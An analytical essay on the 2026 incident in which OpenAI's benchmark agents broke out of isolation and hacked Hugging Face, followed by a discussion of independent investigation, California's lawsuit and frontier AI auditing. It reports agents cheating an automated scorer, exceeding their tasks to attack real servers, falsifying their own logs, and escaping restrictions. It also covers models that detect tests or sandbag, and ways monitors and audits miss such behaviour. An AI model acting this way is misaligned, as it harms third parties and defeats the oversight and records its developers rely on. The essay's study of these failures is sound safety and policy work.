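In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI investigated itself and let three outside researchers examine part of the evidence. OpenAI's report and the researchers' report both came out on August 26, so readers can compare a developer's account of a serious failure with an outside one.

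### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well a model can find and use security flaws. Each agent, a copy of a model working on its own task, had to break into a practice target through one specified flaw. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It intended to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the internet.

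Many of the tasks were impossible because the specified flaw didn't provide a way in. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Agents with impossible tasks looked for other ways to get a passing score. They found a way to exchange messages, and some reached the internet. Between July 11 and 13, they used login credentials that people had left exposed online, ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories.

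Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. It disclosed the breach on July 16 and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI received an alert about its own systems on July 19, connected it to the Hugging Face breach the next day and announced its role on July 21.

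Hugging Face also published its own account. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face's investigators reconstructed about 17,600 actions and found that the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets apparently linked to hacking benchmarks. Hugging Face had its own logs, so it didn't have to rely on OpenAI for evidence, but it had a commercial reason to play down its losses.

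### The warnings OpenAI missed

OpenAI's report is most useful for its account of the weeks before the attack. Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and noticed forbidden internet access. On June 27, a monitoring tool detected suspicious activity, which responders traced to a hacking test. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. On July 4, the agents' activity knocked out a shared internal service. Responders rebuilt the service after finding that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on July 7, and four days later the agents were inside Hugging Face.

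An outsider would have struggled to learn any of this without OpenAI's help. OpenAI acknowledged that, in hindsight, some of the signals could have led to an earlier response. It said the leaders responsible for incident response hadn't grasped the significance of the agents' messages. It was still reviewing how its staff handle such incidents, and the public has only OpenAI's account of what they knew.

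OpenAI claimed that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That may be true, but staff had already received alerts on June 27 and July 5, and the tests continued. National Grid Electricity Transmission likewise had a warning about its North Hyde transformer years before the fire. OpenAI has addressed this problem in its new plan, under which it expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm.

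### Six days inside OpenAI

The outside researchers were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, who worked under contract to METR. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they write that they spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models for their analysis.

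They agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. OpenAI set the period they would cover, June 26 to July 13. The table compares the subjects of the two reports.

| Subject | OpenAI's report | Outside report |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier warnings | From May onward | Briefly, from June 26 |
| Agents' messages and reasoning | Yes | Yes, in much more detail |
| How training encouraged the behavior | Yes | No |
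| Later damage to OpenAI's own systems | Yes | No |
| Whether OpenAI's fixes would work | Yes | No |

METR had called for a more extensive investigation. The Decoder reported that a full one would examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehavior and whether the developer's remedies would work, and that it could take weeks or months. OpenAI found that cheating had increased during training. It also found in early experiments that its public safeguards could make agents over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the benchmark. The METR and Redwood researchers didn't check these findings, which are among the most important in OpenAI's report. OpenAI did hire the security company CrowdStrike to help validate key findings.

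The researchers' access improved as they asked for more. According to the timeline that Redwood Research published with the report, OpenAI first provided about 80 transcripts (records of an agent's actions and reasoning), and then about 200 more. It selected these by searching for signs of the intrusion. The researchers took a random sample of the agents' messages and checked whether the agents that wrote them appeared in the transcripts. They concluded that the transcripts covered only a minority of the agents' activity. OpenAI repeated the test and estimated the share at about 30%.

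OpenAI had earlier declined a request for broader data because collecting it would take too long, but it now invited the researchers back for a third visit and gave them about 1,200 transcripts. In a new sample of 100 messages, they traced 93 to the exact point where an agent had written them, and almost all the others to a probable source. From the larger set, they also learned for the first time that agents had successfully falsified parts of their own records. An investigation that ended after the two days originally planned would have missed this.

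The researchers couldn't search OpenAI's systems directly or question the internal model that had done most of the hacking. They also had far too much material to read, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved in the attack. These agents made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. One attacking agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with an innocent-sounding note, and the AI analyst didn't make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues couldn't rule out that some of the AI analysts had lied to them. A human reader would probably have made fewer errors, but no human team could have covered the material in six days.

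OpenAI could remove non-public information from the outside report, and it limited the researchers to thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. The researchers could describe these terms and say whether any redaction mattered. They stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

The investigators were also unusually frank about their incentives. They knew that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in, and they wrote that this had affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, though they stood by their conclusions. A METR staff member told California senators about the same "soft pressure". Having the state pay evaluators, as the Gujarat researchers paid auditors from a central pool, wouldn't remove this pressure, because METR took no fee here and instead needs OpenAI's permission to come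 back.

### Where the accounts differ

The two reports agree on the basic events but aren't fully independent. OpenAI supplied the researchers' data and used their work in its own analysis. The researchers didn't see OpenAI's report before publication or try to verify it.

The outside report describes the agents' cooperation much more clearly. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 joined the attack. Their written reasoning shows they recognized that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. The researchers also searched for agents that had tried to warn a human. They found none, though between three and six had briefly considered it.

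OpenAI concluded that the agents wanted to find solutions to their tasks, and Hugging Face's investigators thought much the same. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many agents were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution and had worked out what answer to submit, but they believed the scorer would reject it if they had obtained it by cheating.

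If the agents were only looking for solutions, OpenAI could remove much of the incentive by making solutions inaccessible to them. That wouldn't stop an agent that was trying to study the scorer. The researchers' explanation seems better supported because they could follow the agents' discussions through nearly all the relevant messages, though they relied on AI analysts to do so.

The reports also appear to conflict on whether the agents altered the evidence. OpenAI stated that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The researchers found falsified entries in at least 96 of their transcripts, or about 7%, all of them small and obvious tests. Both statements could be true if OpenAI's monitors use different logs. The researchers couldn't rule out more skillful falsification, which would be harder to detect. Auditors of AI agents therefore need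 to protect records from the agents themselves. Grid auditors seldom face this problem, because a power plant's voltage regulator can't rewrite the plant's logbook.

### Two months before anyone noticed

Hugging Face detected its intruder within days. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. OpenAI didn't learn of the breach until August, and the Australian government heard about it in September.

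Under self-reporting, it was up to OpenAI to look for the breach, recognize it as serious, and decide when to tell the government and how much to tell. Laws that set a reporting deadline usually count from when the company discovers an incident. A strict deadline could therefore have shortened the delay between August and September, but it would not have affected the two months before that.

To shorten the first delay, someone has to search the records sooner. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI searched millions of old training and test records for similar behavior. An outside auditor with access to a random sample of those records could routinely do some of this searching, and could estimate how many incidents the company misses in its own searches.

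### When the test causes the harm

Tests by developers other than OpenAI also went wrong. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had breached three organizations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. Meta has also said its systems hacked into places they shouldn't have, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). TRT Haber's *California, Hugging Face saldırısı nedeniyle OpenAI'a dava açtı* reports that Google has also disclosed similar attacks.

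Some of the year's breaches occurred during tests that involved Irregular, an outside firm that evaluates AI models, so outside testing can create risk as well as reduce it. Pipeline companies test pipes with water instead of gas so that a rupture does little damage. Similarly, a hacking test is safe only if the targets are dummies and the model can't reach real ones. A configuration mistake by either the developer or an outside firm can turn the test into a real attack.

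Adding an outside firm can also make it less clear who is watching the test. The developer may assume that the firm has secured the environment, while the firm assumes that the developer is monitoring its own model. A contract could settle this by naming one party to check the boundary before the test and another to monitor it throughout. Regulators would then have to supervise whether evaluators work safely as well as honestly.

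### Evidence that a company must hand over

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation of OpenAI in September 2026 and sued the company on November 16. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing and created a public nuisance. No court has ruled on these claims.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI had attributed it to a rare and unexpected combination of events. The warnings in OpenAI's own report give the state's argument some support. Before July 8, staff had seen agents exchange messages, reach the internet and take over an internal service, though they hadn't seen hundreds of agents jointly attack another company.

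The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. According to IBTimes UK, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 such incidents. The outlet's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that the 80-plus cases are self-reported and aren't 80 confirmed cyberattacks. If the numbers are right, investigators learned of about three times as many incidents as OpenAI had made public.

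California seems to have learned little else. The state claims that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. OpenAI replied that it had engaged constructively with the attorney general and that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found. So far, the three invited researchers have published far more about the agents' behavior than the state has. But California can ask a court to order OpenAI to produce documents, unlike the researchers, who could only request them.

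One allegation concerns OpenAI's repairs. On September 20, an agent in a training run escaped its restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. According to the complaint, OpenAI's systems detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before staff intervened. OpenAI's August plan set a target of notifying staff within 30 minutes and gave them another 30 to rule out a false alarm. If the allegation is accurate, the new procedure either wasn't fully working or failed at the same step as in June.

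The NTSB, the federal agency that investigated the Boeing and PG&E accidents, combines the strengths of both approaches. It has technical specialists and often relies on a manufacturer's engineers, but it can also subpoena records and testimony. The company doesn't choose the NTSB's questions or control its conclusions. A company that withholds evidence also risks prosecution, as PG&E's conviction for obstruction showed.

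California's lawsuit may make developers less candid when they investigate themselves, because the state built its case partly from OpenAI's own disclosures. Colorado's regulators similarly used Coors's study of its emissions against the brewer. Federal law addresses this problem in NTSB investigations by keeping the agency's conclusions about an accident out of lawsuits for damages. Companies therefore have less reason to fight those conclusions, although plaintiffs can still use the underlying facts.

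## Whether infrastructure auditing carries over to advanced AI

An auditor of a frontier AI developer can't count on any of the six conditions that hold when an auditor checks a power plant's voltage control. The power plant auditor has a written standard to apply and plant records to compare with it. The auditor's pay doesn't depend on the plant, and plenty of engineers could do the job. The generator will probably be the same machine next year, and it doesn't work differently when someone is watching. Some of these conditions would be much easier to create for AI audits than others.

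### A standard to apply

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., January 2026) is one of the most detailed proposals for auditing advanced AI. It acknowledges that nobody has yet written auditing criteria for frontier AI that are both specific enough and widely accepted. A grid auditor can check whether voltage stayed within its permitted range, but no similar number separates a safe AI model from a dangerous one.

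Even measuring a model's capability can be difficult. OpenAI has proposed that companies prove they have adequate safeguards before their models pass agreed levels of capability. It would base those levels partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that laboratories can't easily compare their scores and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the scores OpenAI has published.

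Auditors could instead test a developer's specific claims about its own safety, as the evaluator Apollo Research proposes in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo is testing four such claims at OpenAI, including that training didn't encourage models to subvert their developers and that no model has tried to do so during internal use. The weakness of this approach is that a developer may agree to tests only of claims it expects to hold up.

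AI could still get standards, since the North American grid had no enforceable ones until 2007. But AI changes much faster than a grid. Brundage and colleagues suggest keeping the goals of an audit fixed and letting its methods change.

### What auditors can see

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether auditors could find a problem deliberately hidden in a language model. They trained the model to pursue a secret objective, then asked four teams to investigate it without telling them what the objective was. Three teams identified the objective. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) point out in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that the teams had different access. A team given the training data and the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) succeeded, while the team that could only send the model prompts and read its answers failed. Only one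 team was restricted in this way, so skill or luck could also explain the difference.

A larger experiment gave less encouraging results for deep access. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as secret loyalty to a country. They had an AI agent investigate each model and make ten guesses about what it was hiding. When the agent could only converse with the model, one of its guesses was right in about 36% of runs. The best additional tool, which didn't require access to the model's internals, raised this to 58%. Tools that inspected the internals were less effective, though human experts might have used them better. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model, and an auditor can't choose how a real model is trained.

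Goyal and colleagues found that the value of access to a model depends on what the auditor is trying to find. In simulated audits, they varied how far an auditor could see into a model, how many queries it could make and how much computing power it had. Extra queries and computing power helped most in testing whether a model treated two groups differently. Access mattered most in detecting when a developer had swapped in the model's answer to a different question. Both tests used small models, so the results may not hold for frontier AI. But they suggest that regulators should decide what an audit is meant to find before debating how much access it needs.

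Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks people matter more than documents in an audit. He told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none.

OpenAI's November agreements with four evaluators are weak on access, although Sam Altman had promised outsiders "employee-like access". Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI will choose which employees Apollo's team can speak to. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. It also quotes a critic, Sydney Von Arx of the safety group Nightingale,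 who says none of the evaluators can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answered that evaluators can ask to meet other employees, that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

Apollo is also limited in what it can publish. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes terms that let Apollo report what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined. OpenAI can't demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavorable.

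A doubt that a Boeing engineer raised about the 737 MAX never reached the FAA. Evaluators who meet only the employees a company has picked could easily miss a similar doubt.

### Auditors who want to be let back in

In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who worked on the state's new auditor laws, says evaluators have told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." The remark is secondhand, but the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack made a similar admission in their own report.

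One proposed remedy is for companies and governments to pay evaluators from a common pool. Anthropic supports this, as does Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, who compares the present arrangement to the bond market before 2008, when sellers could shop around for a favorable rating.

Pooled payment would bring AI auditing closer to the North American grid's system, but it wouldn't solve the problem Bauer-Kahan described, because even unpaid evaluators need the developer's permission to return. Solving it would require a right of access that the developer can't withdraw.

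More than 100 researchers and evaluators signed AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want evaluators to have no other significant business with the developers they assess, and to keep their funding and be safe from retaliatory lawsuits if their findings are unflattering. They also want evaluators to have the same access as the developer's own highly privileged employees.

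Auditors of frontier AI would find it hard to be financially independent because there are so few developers. In other fields, according to Brundage and colleagues, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an audit firm's annual fees may threaten its independence. If a firm's only clients were the six companies that signed the White House accord, and all six paid the same amount, each would provide about 17% of its fees.

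Working inside a company can also make an auditor less independent. Chiodo told Krywko that auditors with a badge, a desk and an invitation to Friday drinks start to see the staff as friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, called the setup "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Nuclear inspectors also spend all year at one plant, but they work for a regulator that can shut it down.

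### Findings that expire

Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate finding about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. Even the shortest audit they propose usually takes a few weeks, and OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-6.1 Astra less than a month after GPT-6 Astra.

One proposal is to audit each part of an AI company as often as that part changes. An auditor might review management and safety culture once or twice a year, examine training runs and releases as they happen, and monitor the model's everyday behavior automatically. A certificate would name the version and safeguards it covered and lapse after any important change. But there is no agreement on how large a change to an AI system should cancel a certificate.

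Audits of the finished model can also come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of a final version couldn't have caught the Hugging Face attack, which happened much earlier in development. Apollo does this kind of work and would benefit from more demand for it, but OpenAI's account of the attack supports the point.

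### Models that behave differently under test

Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to recognize an emissions test, but an AI model may respond to signs of a test even if nobody designed it to. In August 2026, the evaluator Transluce reported that frontier models behaved differently depending on who the user appeared to be. The differences were small on average, but models gave more cautious answers to users who appeared to be AI company employees. Krywko reports that the written reasoning of older models sometimes mentioned recognizing the person, while that of newer models no longer does.

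A model could also hide what it can do. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave a team five models, some trained to conceal their abilities. The team classified only one correctly at first, and two after getting more access.

Chiodo wants auditors to sample how a model behaves when it doesn't detect that it is being observed, much as road tests exposed Volkswagen's emissions cheating. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that such samples don't reveal new problems before they happen. An auditor probably needs both records of ordinary use, to measure how common a known problem is, and tests, to look for new ones. But if the model can recognize the tests, passing them is weaker evidence of safety than it would be for a pipe or a relay. Rare failures would be hard to rule out by testing even if the model behaved the same way in tests as in ordinary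 use.

### Too few people who can do the work

Chiodo thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team. Guidelines by Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology and his colleagues call for specialists in subjects as different as cybersecurity, mental health and physical safety. But many of the people who understand frontier AI own shares in the companies that make it. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit but let other team members hold shares if they disclose them. They also suggest training university researchers as auditors.

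The small number of frontier developers makes auditing them easier to staff. Audit teams of 40 for each of the six companies in the White House accord would total 240 people, slightly fewer than the compliance staff of NERC and its regions. Apollo's team at OpenAI has six people. The harder problem is finding people with the right skills who don't already work for a developer.

### Four levels of assurance

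Brundage and colleagues propose that every audit report state how much confidence it can support, using four "AI Assurance Levels". The costs in the table are their own very rough estimates.

| Level | Time | Access | What the audit could still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Prompts and answers, plus a few internal documents | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
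| 2 | Months | Some model internals, sample logs and staff interviews | Sophisticated fraud and undisclosed training runs | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Several years | All models, records and relevant staff | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous | Everything, with hardware checks and surprise inspections | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

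They recommend level 1 for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They consider levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible. A level 2 auditor still assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving it, so such an audit would suit a case like Hornsea 1, where nobody seems to have lied, better than one like Volkswagen.

The cost is modest for these companies, since $1 million is 0.2% of the revenue threshold for California's heaviest duties. The proposal also includes an oversight body that could have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access, similar to the back-checks in Gujarat.

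Some of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo and Transluce, which already do this kind of assessment, so they stand to benefit from more demand for it. The paper also justifies outside audits partly by the poor record of companies "checking their own homework" in other industries. Companies do have that record, but outside reviewers also approved Oroville Dam before its spillways failed and the dam at Brumadinho before it collapsed.

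### A NERC for AI

Christopher Covino, an AI policy researcher, proposed overseeing AI developers the way the electric grid is overseen, in an article for CEPA, a think tank. An industry body would write and enforce safety standards for the developers, and a federal agency would approve the standards and oversee the body. Covino thought Congress was more likely to approve this than a new regulator. He acknowledged the danger of lax standards and regulatory capture, and wanted the agency to be technically competent and civil society to have a say.

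Power companies share a grid, so each has a reason to want its neighbors to comply. AI developers share a reputation, as nuclear companies do, but they also compete to release the next model first. The law professors who criticized NERC worried that established companies would write rules to suit themselves. That danger is greater in AI, where a few companies build nearly all the leading models.

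The parts of NERC's system most useful for AI are its power to impose fines and its method of paying auditors. A legislature could copy both without letting AI developers write the standards.

Developers may create their own standards body first. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027. Unless a law made its rules mandatory, this body would be more like NERC in 2003, when NERC's rules were voluntary.

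### Safety cases before training runs

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, these would be full safety cases, like those for offshore platforms. OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star" because new abilities in AI models make it hard to match the rigor of aviation or nuclear power. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, likewise describe the debate about safety cases for frontier AI as nascent.

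The guidelines address several failures from the summer. Developers would keep tamper-proof records of what agents do, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that several senior managers would review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the run. A run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged an urgent alert in time. But the guidelines cover only this stage of training, not how the company or its customers later use the model.

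OpenAI's reviewers have a veto, which most outside auditors lack, but it doesn't make them independent. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that by November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved to the next stage. A company advisory group may review these decisions, and a board committee may oversee them. OpenAI therefore writes and judges its own safety cases, much as the Ministry of Defence did with the Nimrod aircraft. The outside evaluators could find flaws in these safety cases, but they can't reject them.

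OpenAI's decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra shows that an internal review can stop a product. The company's tests had found the model more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to exceed its instructions. But Altman also said the model wouldn't have been good for users, so OpenAI had commercial as well as safety reasons to cancel it. The decision is therefore weaker evidence that an internal review would stop a model customers wanted.

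### Minimal compliance and false confidence

O'Shaughnessy and his colleagues warn that when the law requires an assessment, organizations tend to do the minimum, and assessors find it harder to win support for deeper changes. Bauer-Kahan argues instead that strong legal requirements can prevent companies from testing their models just for show. Evidence from Gujarat partly supports both views, since compulsory audits there were unreliable until the researchers reformed them.

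An audit can also make people feel safer than they should, as the consultants' reviews did at Oroville Dam. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to say exactly what they did, such as testing a model for three weeks through its public interface, and to limit their conclusion to that. This would help careful readers, but many customers and investors may notice only that the company passed an audit.

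These dangers strengthen the case for leaving more to developers, who know their systems best. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes that internal teams have the deepest technical access. They also work with the systems every day. An outside auditor who misunderstands a model may demand changes that waste time or make it less safe. But outsiders often see behavior that doesn't appear in a developer's tests. For example, Hugging Face noticed the attack on its servers before OpenAI did.

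OpenAI has given a reason for shared rules. It said that pausing its training had put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it made such choices without knowing whether other laboratories met comparable standards. A developer may find it easier to be careful if a third party can confirm that its rivals are being careful too.

### What an auditor could certify now

Security controls are the easiest place to start, because auditors already have standards and experienced testers for them. Before a hacking test, for example, an outside team could try to reach the internet from the test environment and report any route it found. It would have to repeat the check whenever the developer changed the environment.

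Auditors could also check whether a developer follows its published framework. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company assesses and reduces severe risks from the models it releases and, in some cases, those it uses internally. An auditor could choose several releases and check whether the promised assessments took place beforehand and whether anyone overruled them. This would show whether the company followed its framework, but not whether the framework was good enough.

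Outsiders would probably learn more from incident records. If neither the company nor its AI agents could alter the records, an auditor could search a random sample for misbehavior the company had missed and measure how long staff took to respond to alerts.

No auditor can yet certify that a frontier model has no hidden objective, that it has shown everything it can do, or that it will behave in use as it did in tests. Ruling out a secret training run would take an audit at level 3 or 4. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought these levels might become possible during 2027 if developers and others invested heavily soon, but called the timing uncertain. An auditor could confirm that OpenAI paused a run within 30 minutes of an alert, but not that its monitors would flag every dangerous action.
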